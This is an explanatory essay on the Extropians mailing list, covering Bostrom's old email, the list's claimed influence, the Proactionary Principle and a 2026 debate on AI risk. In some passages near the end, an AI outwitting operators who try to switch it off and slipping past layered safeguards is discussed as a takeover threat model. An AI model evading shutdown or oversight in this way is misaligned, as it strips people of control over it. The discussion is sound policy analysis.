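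In another 2002 work, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. By this definition, a permanent global tyranny could qualify even without extinction. Bostrom asked what could prevent the open-ended future that the Principles of Extropy had treated mainly as something to pursue.

### The racist email

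On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent to the list about 26 years earlier, after hearing that someone was searching the archives for embarrassing material. In the email, part of a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that he believed black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* reported the contents later that month.

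In his *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and said that it did not represent his views then or now and that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He attributed differences in cognitive ability partly to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and he left the question to others. Critics objected to that passage as well as to the email, because he had not rejected the claim itself.

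Oxford University, where Bostrom worked, opened an investigation. A spokesperson told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that the university condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". According to the investigation's outcome, which Bostrom later added to his page, the university told him on 10 August 2023 that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed his apology was sincere.

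### Did the list lead to Bitcoin, AI risk research and rationalism?

McFadzean makes the largest claims for the list's influence. His 2025 essay *The Future Is Extropian* traces Bitcoin, research on artificial general intelligence, the study of existential risk and the rationalist movement to the extropian community of the 1990s. He describes the list as a "distributed research environment" where people from different fields criticised each other's ideas directly but in good faith. He knew many of the people involved, but he also ran the list and was a director of the institute, so he has a stake in how its influence is judged.

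There is good support for the claim about rationalism, meaning the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to form true beliefs and make better decisions. Hanson started *Overcoming Bias* in 2006 with support from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky wrote for it until he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been on the Extropians list together, and two of them continued a dispute they had begun there. LessWrong was still not an extropian project, since many of its readers had never heard of More's principles.

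The Extropians list has strong links to the people and institutions concerned with AI risk, but weaker links to their ideas. In his 1999 post, Yudkowsky treated the Extropy Institute as a possible model for his own institute. But most of the basic arguments are older than the list. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of them in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In 1863 Samuel Butler worried that machines would replace humans as the dominant agents on Earth. In 1970 Good wrote that switching off a superintelligent machine might not work, because it would outwit its operators, so people had to concentrate on its motives. The idea of a singleton also had a precursor in a 1966 prediction that a race to build such machines would end with one central authority ruling the world. Muehlhauser still credits the list with important new ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky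 and others later developed.

Bitcoin is the least certain case. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, announced it in 2008 on the Cryptography mailing list, which Metzger owns, according to CryptoCoinsNews. Finney received the first bitcoin payment, and Nakamoto's paper cites "b-money", a proposal by Wei Dai, who was also on the Extropians list. But Dai published b-money on the cypherpunks' list, where Finney and Nick Szabo were active too. Cypherpunks had their own reasons for wanting digital cash, and nobody has established who Nakamoto is. The extropians discussed digital money early and seriously, but the same people could have brought the idea to Bitcoin without the list.

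Critics of these movements describe a similar lineage. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to extropianism, effective altruism tries to do the most good on the basis of evidence, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future. In the paper behind DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics and motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence.

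In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of this, writing that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share even when they disagree. For example, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to shape the future more than almost anything else. Brennan objects, however, that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the critics' own language about millenarian movements comes from a narrow religious and philosophical tradition.

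McFadzean is proud of this lineage and Gebru and Torres are alarmed by it, but all three infer too readily that members of the list shared a doctrine. Bostrom's email is evidence about Bostrom and about what people could post on the list. It does not show that concern about AI risk depends on racist beliefs, just as Finney's posts do not show that Bitcoin depends on extropian beliefs.

### How good were the predictions?

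In 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok graded forecasts that seven futurists in the extropian circle, including Szabo and Eric Drexler, had made in 1995. They had estimated, for example, when people would achieve indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Drexler came last. He had expected that by 2026 machines would be able to build things molecule by molecule, doctors would be able to revive cryonics patients, and people would have uploaded minds to computers. Tabarrok graded him three years before that date, but as of December 2026 none of the three has happened.

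Drexler had done better in 1986, when he predicted that a worldwide hypertext system would arrive within about a decade, as the World Wide Web did. Tabarrok was also surprised that in 1996 the extropians had already covered so much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk. They were much better at predicting which technologies people would argue about than when those technologies would arrive.

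## What does the Proactionary Principle say, and does it hold up?

Under More's Proactionary Principle, people are free to innovate unless someone shows that a restriction would do more good than harm, counting lost benefits as harm. The principle works well as a checklist for ordinary risks but much less well for a technology with a small chance of irreversible disaster, because some of its rules then support going ahead and others support stopping. More and Yudkowsky now disagree about one such technology, advanced AI.

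### How the principle arose

In October 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics published *Beyond Therapy*, a report on using biotechnology to improve healthy people as well as to treat the sick. The council worried that pursuing such improvements, including much longer lives, could damage things people value. The Extropy Institute responded with the Vital Progress Summit, an online discussion that Vita-More chaired from 15 to 29 February 2004. The institute called the report "ultraconservative" and accused opponents of biotechnology of using the precautionary principle to turn the public against research that could cure disease. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective measures before scientists have established a harm.

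The institute wanted the summit to produce a short response to the precautionary principle, and More wrote one, drawing on the discussions and keynote statements. None of the thirteen advertised keynote speakers was a prominent defender of precaution, so he had little opposition to test his ideas against.

More's *The Proactionary Principle* first appeared in 2004 as version 1.0, a draft for public comment with seven factors to consider. Version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), came out on 29 July 2005 and lists ten factors, although its introduction refers to nine. That November, More posted an "almost-final version" to the email list and asked for comments (More 2005, *The Proactionary Principle*). He was then halfway through writing a book on the subject. The next section uses the text he posted on his blog in March 2008.

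The 2004 draft mostly covered when to restrict a technology. In 2005 More added rules about how to decide, such as consulting the people affected and reviewing the decision later. He also moved the important rule that proven threats should be dealt with before hypothetical ones. It was a general principle in 2004, but from November 2005 it was one of several criteria for choosing among protective measures.

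### The ten component principles

In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, More put the principle most briefly as "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." He then divided it into ten parts.

1. Guard the Freedom to Innovate. Anyone who wants to restrict a new technology has the burden of proof, because the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity.
2. Use Best Objective Methods. Decision-makers should follow an explicit procedure and rely on science instead of public emotion. They should disclose how they made their forecasts, choose disinterested experts and have someone argue the opposite case.
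3. Be Comprehensive. They should compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing. They should count what people lose by giving up a technology, and the risks of whatever replaces it.
4. Embrace Input. They should consider everyone the decision may affect, and listen to those people or their legitimate representatives.
5. Simplify. The method should be no more complex than the other principles require.
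6. Prioritize and Triage. This applies to choosing among measures against unwanted side effects. Threats to human health come before threats to the environment alone, within reasonable limits. Immediate threats come before remote ones, and proven threats before hypothetical ones. Decision-makers should prefer the measure with the highest expected value, giving priority to threats that are more certain and to harms that are irreversible.
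7. Apply Measures Proportionally. A restriction is worth considering only if the harm is both severe and reasonably likely. If the technology also has benefits, decision-makers should discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. Any restriction should match the size of the harm and be as narrow as it can be while still working.
8. Respect Diversity in Values. People weigh the same values differently, so they should make their own informed trade-offs where possible. This suits a patient who is considering an experimental drug better than it suits a factory whose smoke reaches the neighbours.
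9. Treat Symmetrically. Natural and technological risks should count equally. A poison is just as dangerous if it comes from a plant as if it comes from a laboratory.
10. Revisit and Refresh. Decision-makers should arrange in advance to review the decision, late enough for conditions to have changed but early enough to correct a mistake affordably.

Few people would object to most of this. A supporter of strict environmental rules could accept open forecasts, disinterested experts and later reviews. The controversial parts are the burden of proof, the ranking of proven threats above hypothetical ones, and the requirement that a harm be reasonably likely before anyone considers a restriction. More's phrase for this threshold is "significant probability", but he never gave a number.

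### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. Governments adopted a weak one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective.

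| Rule | When it applies | What follows if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Damage could be serious or irreversible | Uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures; neither side has a stated burden of proof |
| Wingspread Statement | An activity threatens health or the environment | Precautionary measures apply, and the proponent has to make the case for the activity |
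| Proactionary Principle | Someone proposes a restriction | The activity goes ahead until the person proposing the restriction makes the case for it |

More made six complaints about precaution. He said its supporters assume the worst about new technology while ignoring the dangers of doing without it, and that they neglect established threats such as hunger and infection. He also said they treat regulation as harmless, although poorer societies are usually less healthy, and overlook the benefits of technology. His last two complaints were that they make innovators prove that their technology is safe, and that they replace the common law, which holds people liable for foreseeable injuries, with something like an injunction that no court has approved.

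Most of these complaints apply to Wingspread but not to Rio. The Rio wording excludes minor harms, its cost-effectiveness clause makes the cost of regulation relevant, and it does not require innovators to prove safety. The complaint about neglecting established threats is still partly valid, because the Rio rule gives no guidance on dividing money between known and speculative dangers.

More noted these differences but concluded that all versions were inadequate, which invites the objection that he attacked a caricature. He also included, without naming a source, an "alternative formulation" that would forbid any new technology until scientists proved it harmless. His claim that precaution would have prevented X-rays and electricity depends on a version roughly that strict.

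The best reply is that Wingspread is a real document, and that officials can apply even a mild rule harshly. More did say that people could easily use the precautionary principle to block all kinds of technology. But his evidence was thin. One of his examples was Alar, a chemical used on apples that disappeared from the market in 1989, three years before Rio, and More himself blamed misinformed public alarm.

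More also accused supporters of precaution of "illegitimately" shifting the burden of proof, but he then placed it on those who want to restrict new technology. His reason, the value of the freedom to innovate, justifies a presumption in favour of new technology. It is harder to justify an equally strong presumption for every technology, as a simple calculation shows.

### An invented example

Suppose that a new medical technology would save 100 lives a year for ten years, but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 20,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200. The technology would save 1,000 lives, for an expected net gain of 800, so the Proactionary Principle favours going ahead. Under the Wingspread rule, authorities might hold the technology back until its makers had shown it to be safe, and 100 more people would die during each year of waiting.

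Now suppose the accident would kill 1,000,000 people. The expected loss rises to 10,000, ten times the number of lives saved, and expected value favours restriction. (The two sides balance at 100,000 deaths.) But the patients are dying of a known disease, whereas the accident has never happened, so the rule that puts proven threats first favours going ahead.

More could answer that, in the later versions, this ranking only helps people choose among protective measures. Whether to permit a technology would then depend on principle 7, and on whether 1% is a "significant" probability. Principle 6 would still be flawed, because More wanted decision-makers to find the highest expected value "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats". Expected value already gives a 1% threat a hundredth of the weight of an equally harmful certain one. Anyone who also ranks it lower for being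 uncertain counts the uncertainty twice, and can end up ignoring a large but unlikely disaster.

Other parts of the principle support testing the technology before release. Suppose a two-year trial, itself safe, would reduce the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.01%. The technology would then save 800 lives in the remaining eight years against an expected loss of 100, a net gain of 700 lives, compared with zero for a ban and a net loss of 9,000 for immediate release. Under principle 3, decision-makers should look for such alternatives, and under principle 7 they should prefer a narrow restriction to a ban. Used this way, More's principle gives a sensible answer, but only if people ignore its ranking of proven threats above hypothetical ones.

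### Irreversible mistakes

More argued that people learn by acting, and that halting a technology deprives them of that learning. Bostrom had already explained in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because if the first serious mistake ends civilisation, nobody is left to learn from it. He also called for a "proactive" approach, but he meant foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention in advance. The good record of past inventions is weak evidence against him, since people can only look back on a history they survived.

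The principle does give priority to irreversible harms, and no one could discount extinction by arguing that people would adapt to it. But an unprecedented catastrophe remains hypothetical until it happens, so the principle's ranking of threats again gives it less weight.

In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) applied the objection to AI by distinguishing "harm" from "ruin". He argued that regulators should let people make mistakes and learn from them when failures are local. When a failure could be global, he wanted regulators to investigate possible disasters in advance and find a safer route to the benefits.

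More replied in the comments that he had never opposed all caution. He wanted to hold AI companies accountable through existing liability law, product recalls and insurance. But he opposed a central AI department, because regulators have their own incentives and the industries they regulate often capture them. He gave American nuclear regulation as an example of the harm this does.

That is a reasonable warning about regulators, but liability and insurance do not solve Wood's problem. They discourage a company from causing damage it could be made to pay for. They add very little deterrence against a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, and none against one that left no courts to enforce claims.

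### Two other approaches

In 2006 the futurist Jamais Cascio proposed a "reversibility principle" as an alternative to both precaution and More's Proactionary Principle. When a useful technology might cause serious harm, he strongly preferred decisions that people could later undo. Like More, he counted the benefits lost by holding back and wanted people to revisit decisions as they learned more.

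Cascio's rule handles the invented example better than More's ranking does, because a trial can be ended, whereas a million deaths cannot be undone. It also improves on principle 10, since reviewing a decision is pointless if nobody can reverse it. The best proactionary reply is that waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In the example, 200 people die during the two-year trial, so considering reversibility cannot replace comparing the losses on each side.

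The sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipinska used the idea differently in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They thought the division between proactionary and precautionary attitudes could replace the one between left and right. More wanted to protect individuals from interference, but Fuller and Lipinska gave the state a large role in encouraging people to take risks and compensating those who came to harm. Their book shows that a proactionary attitude need not be libertarian. They also wanted to rehabilitate parts of eugenics, and suggested that people might have a duty to take part in research on their own genes. Such a duty is hard to reconcile with the individual choice in More's principle 8.

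### More and Vita-More on AI

More's 2023 essay on AI, which Wood was answering, set out eight conditions that would all have to hold for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI be uncontrollable, deceptive and self-improving. If each condition had a 50% chance once the earlier ones held, the chance of all eight would be about 0.4%. Wood objected that AI could cause disaster in many ways, and each route adds to the total risk. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total risk of about 19%.

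More admitted that he had been uneasy about multiplying, and agreed that adding made sense across the full range of AI risks. But he still thought a list of obstacles was mostly the right way to judge the scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone.

In 2025 More wrote about the speed of technological change in his newsletter *Extropic Thoughts*, publishing "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. According to *Okay, here are the answers to your questions*, a message-board summary that appears to be machine-written, the June essay lists economic, organisational, regulatory and psychological brakes, and More expected a "surge" of progress instead of an explosion. In August More asked whether people could keep technological change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion. A reader replied that American productivity grew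 by 110% from 1950 to 1985 but by only 79% from 1985 to 2020. Another comment was that many believers in the singularity expect a sudden break in the trend, which past figures cannot rule out.

More expressed similar views when he spoke with the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco in *A conversation with Max More*. He doubted that large language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future, and he expected regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology. Prisco had moved in the opposite direction, from finding extropian timelines unrealistic in the 1990s to being much more optimistic because of recent AI.

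Vita-More has emphasized oversight more. In *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World* (2026), she wrote that new technologies bring unintended consequences and that relying on them without ethical oversight is itself a risk.

### The debate with Yudkowsky and Sandberg

On 9 January 2026, More and Vita-More debated AI online with Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and futurist who had also been active on the Extropians list. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear "longtime friends with different views" and promised better questions instead of reassurance. Mindplex published an account by a writer who openly sides with the transhumanists, but the most detailed account is an unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026).

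Yudkowsky, who was once enthusiastic about rapid AI development, argued that a superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with today's "black box" methods, which produce systems whose workings nobody understands. It could do so without hating people, simply because it had another use for their atoms. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

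More answered that people will also die if advanced AI isn't built, because everyone is dying of ageing and AI could help to stop it. According to Stellar Moments, he also feared that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could enforce a ban. He asked why AIs with different training and starting points should all turn against people. He added that language models were reaching their limits and had done nothing truly novel, but this claim became outdated later in the year when AI produced new mathematical proofs.

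Sandberg took the danger seriously but thought that several imperfect safeguards might be enough. This is the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every slice has holes but the holes rarely line up. If three independent safeguards each stopped 90% of failures, only one in a thousand would get through all three. But this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and a superhuman AI that wanted to get out could search for ways past all of them at once. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would fail eventually.

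Vita-More argued for "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the preferences of AI systems as well as trying to control them. She also expected people to adapt and merge with the technology. Her Human+ AI Project objects that Yudkowsky's metaphors assume rigid goals, leave out feedback and oversight, and turn a possibility into a certainty. Yudkowsky's answer on goals was that a system with a thousand aims, none of them friendly to people, would be as dangerous as a system with one. The objection about certainty is stronger, because showing how a disaster could happen does not establish that it must.

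However, the case for a pause does not need certainty. Roughly 100,000 people a day die of age-related causes. If a ten-year pause delayed a cure for ageing by the same ten years, about 365 million more people would die, or a little under 5% of the world's population. A pause that lowered the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points would save lives on average, even without counting future generations. More's doubts about language models also weaken his argument from ageing. If today's AI is unlikely to cure ageing soon, pausing it would lead to fewer deaths, though it would also be less dangerous in the meantime. Medical research with narrower AI could also continue during a pause.

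The burden of proof matters as much here as any estimate. More's first principle requires Yudkowsky to justify a restriction before anyone imposes it, while Yudkowsky would require developers to show that their systems are safe. Neither side can prove its case in advance, so whoever chooses the default largely decides what happens.

Stellar Moments quotes Yudkowsky as saying that they disagreed because of "factual predictive differences", not values. That is mostly right, although More's fear of an authoritarian regime is partly about how much freedom people should give up for safety. They came closest to agreeing on human enhancement. Yudkowsky had some hope for making people more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they have stayed that way. He was also receptive to Sandberg's suggestion to run human minds on computers, if those minds were "extremely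 paranoid" and changed themselves one at a time.
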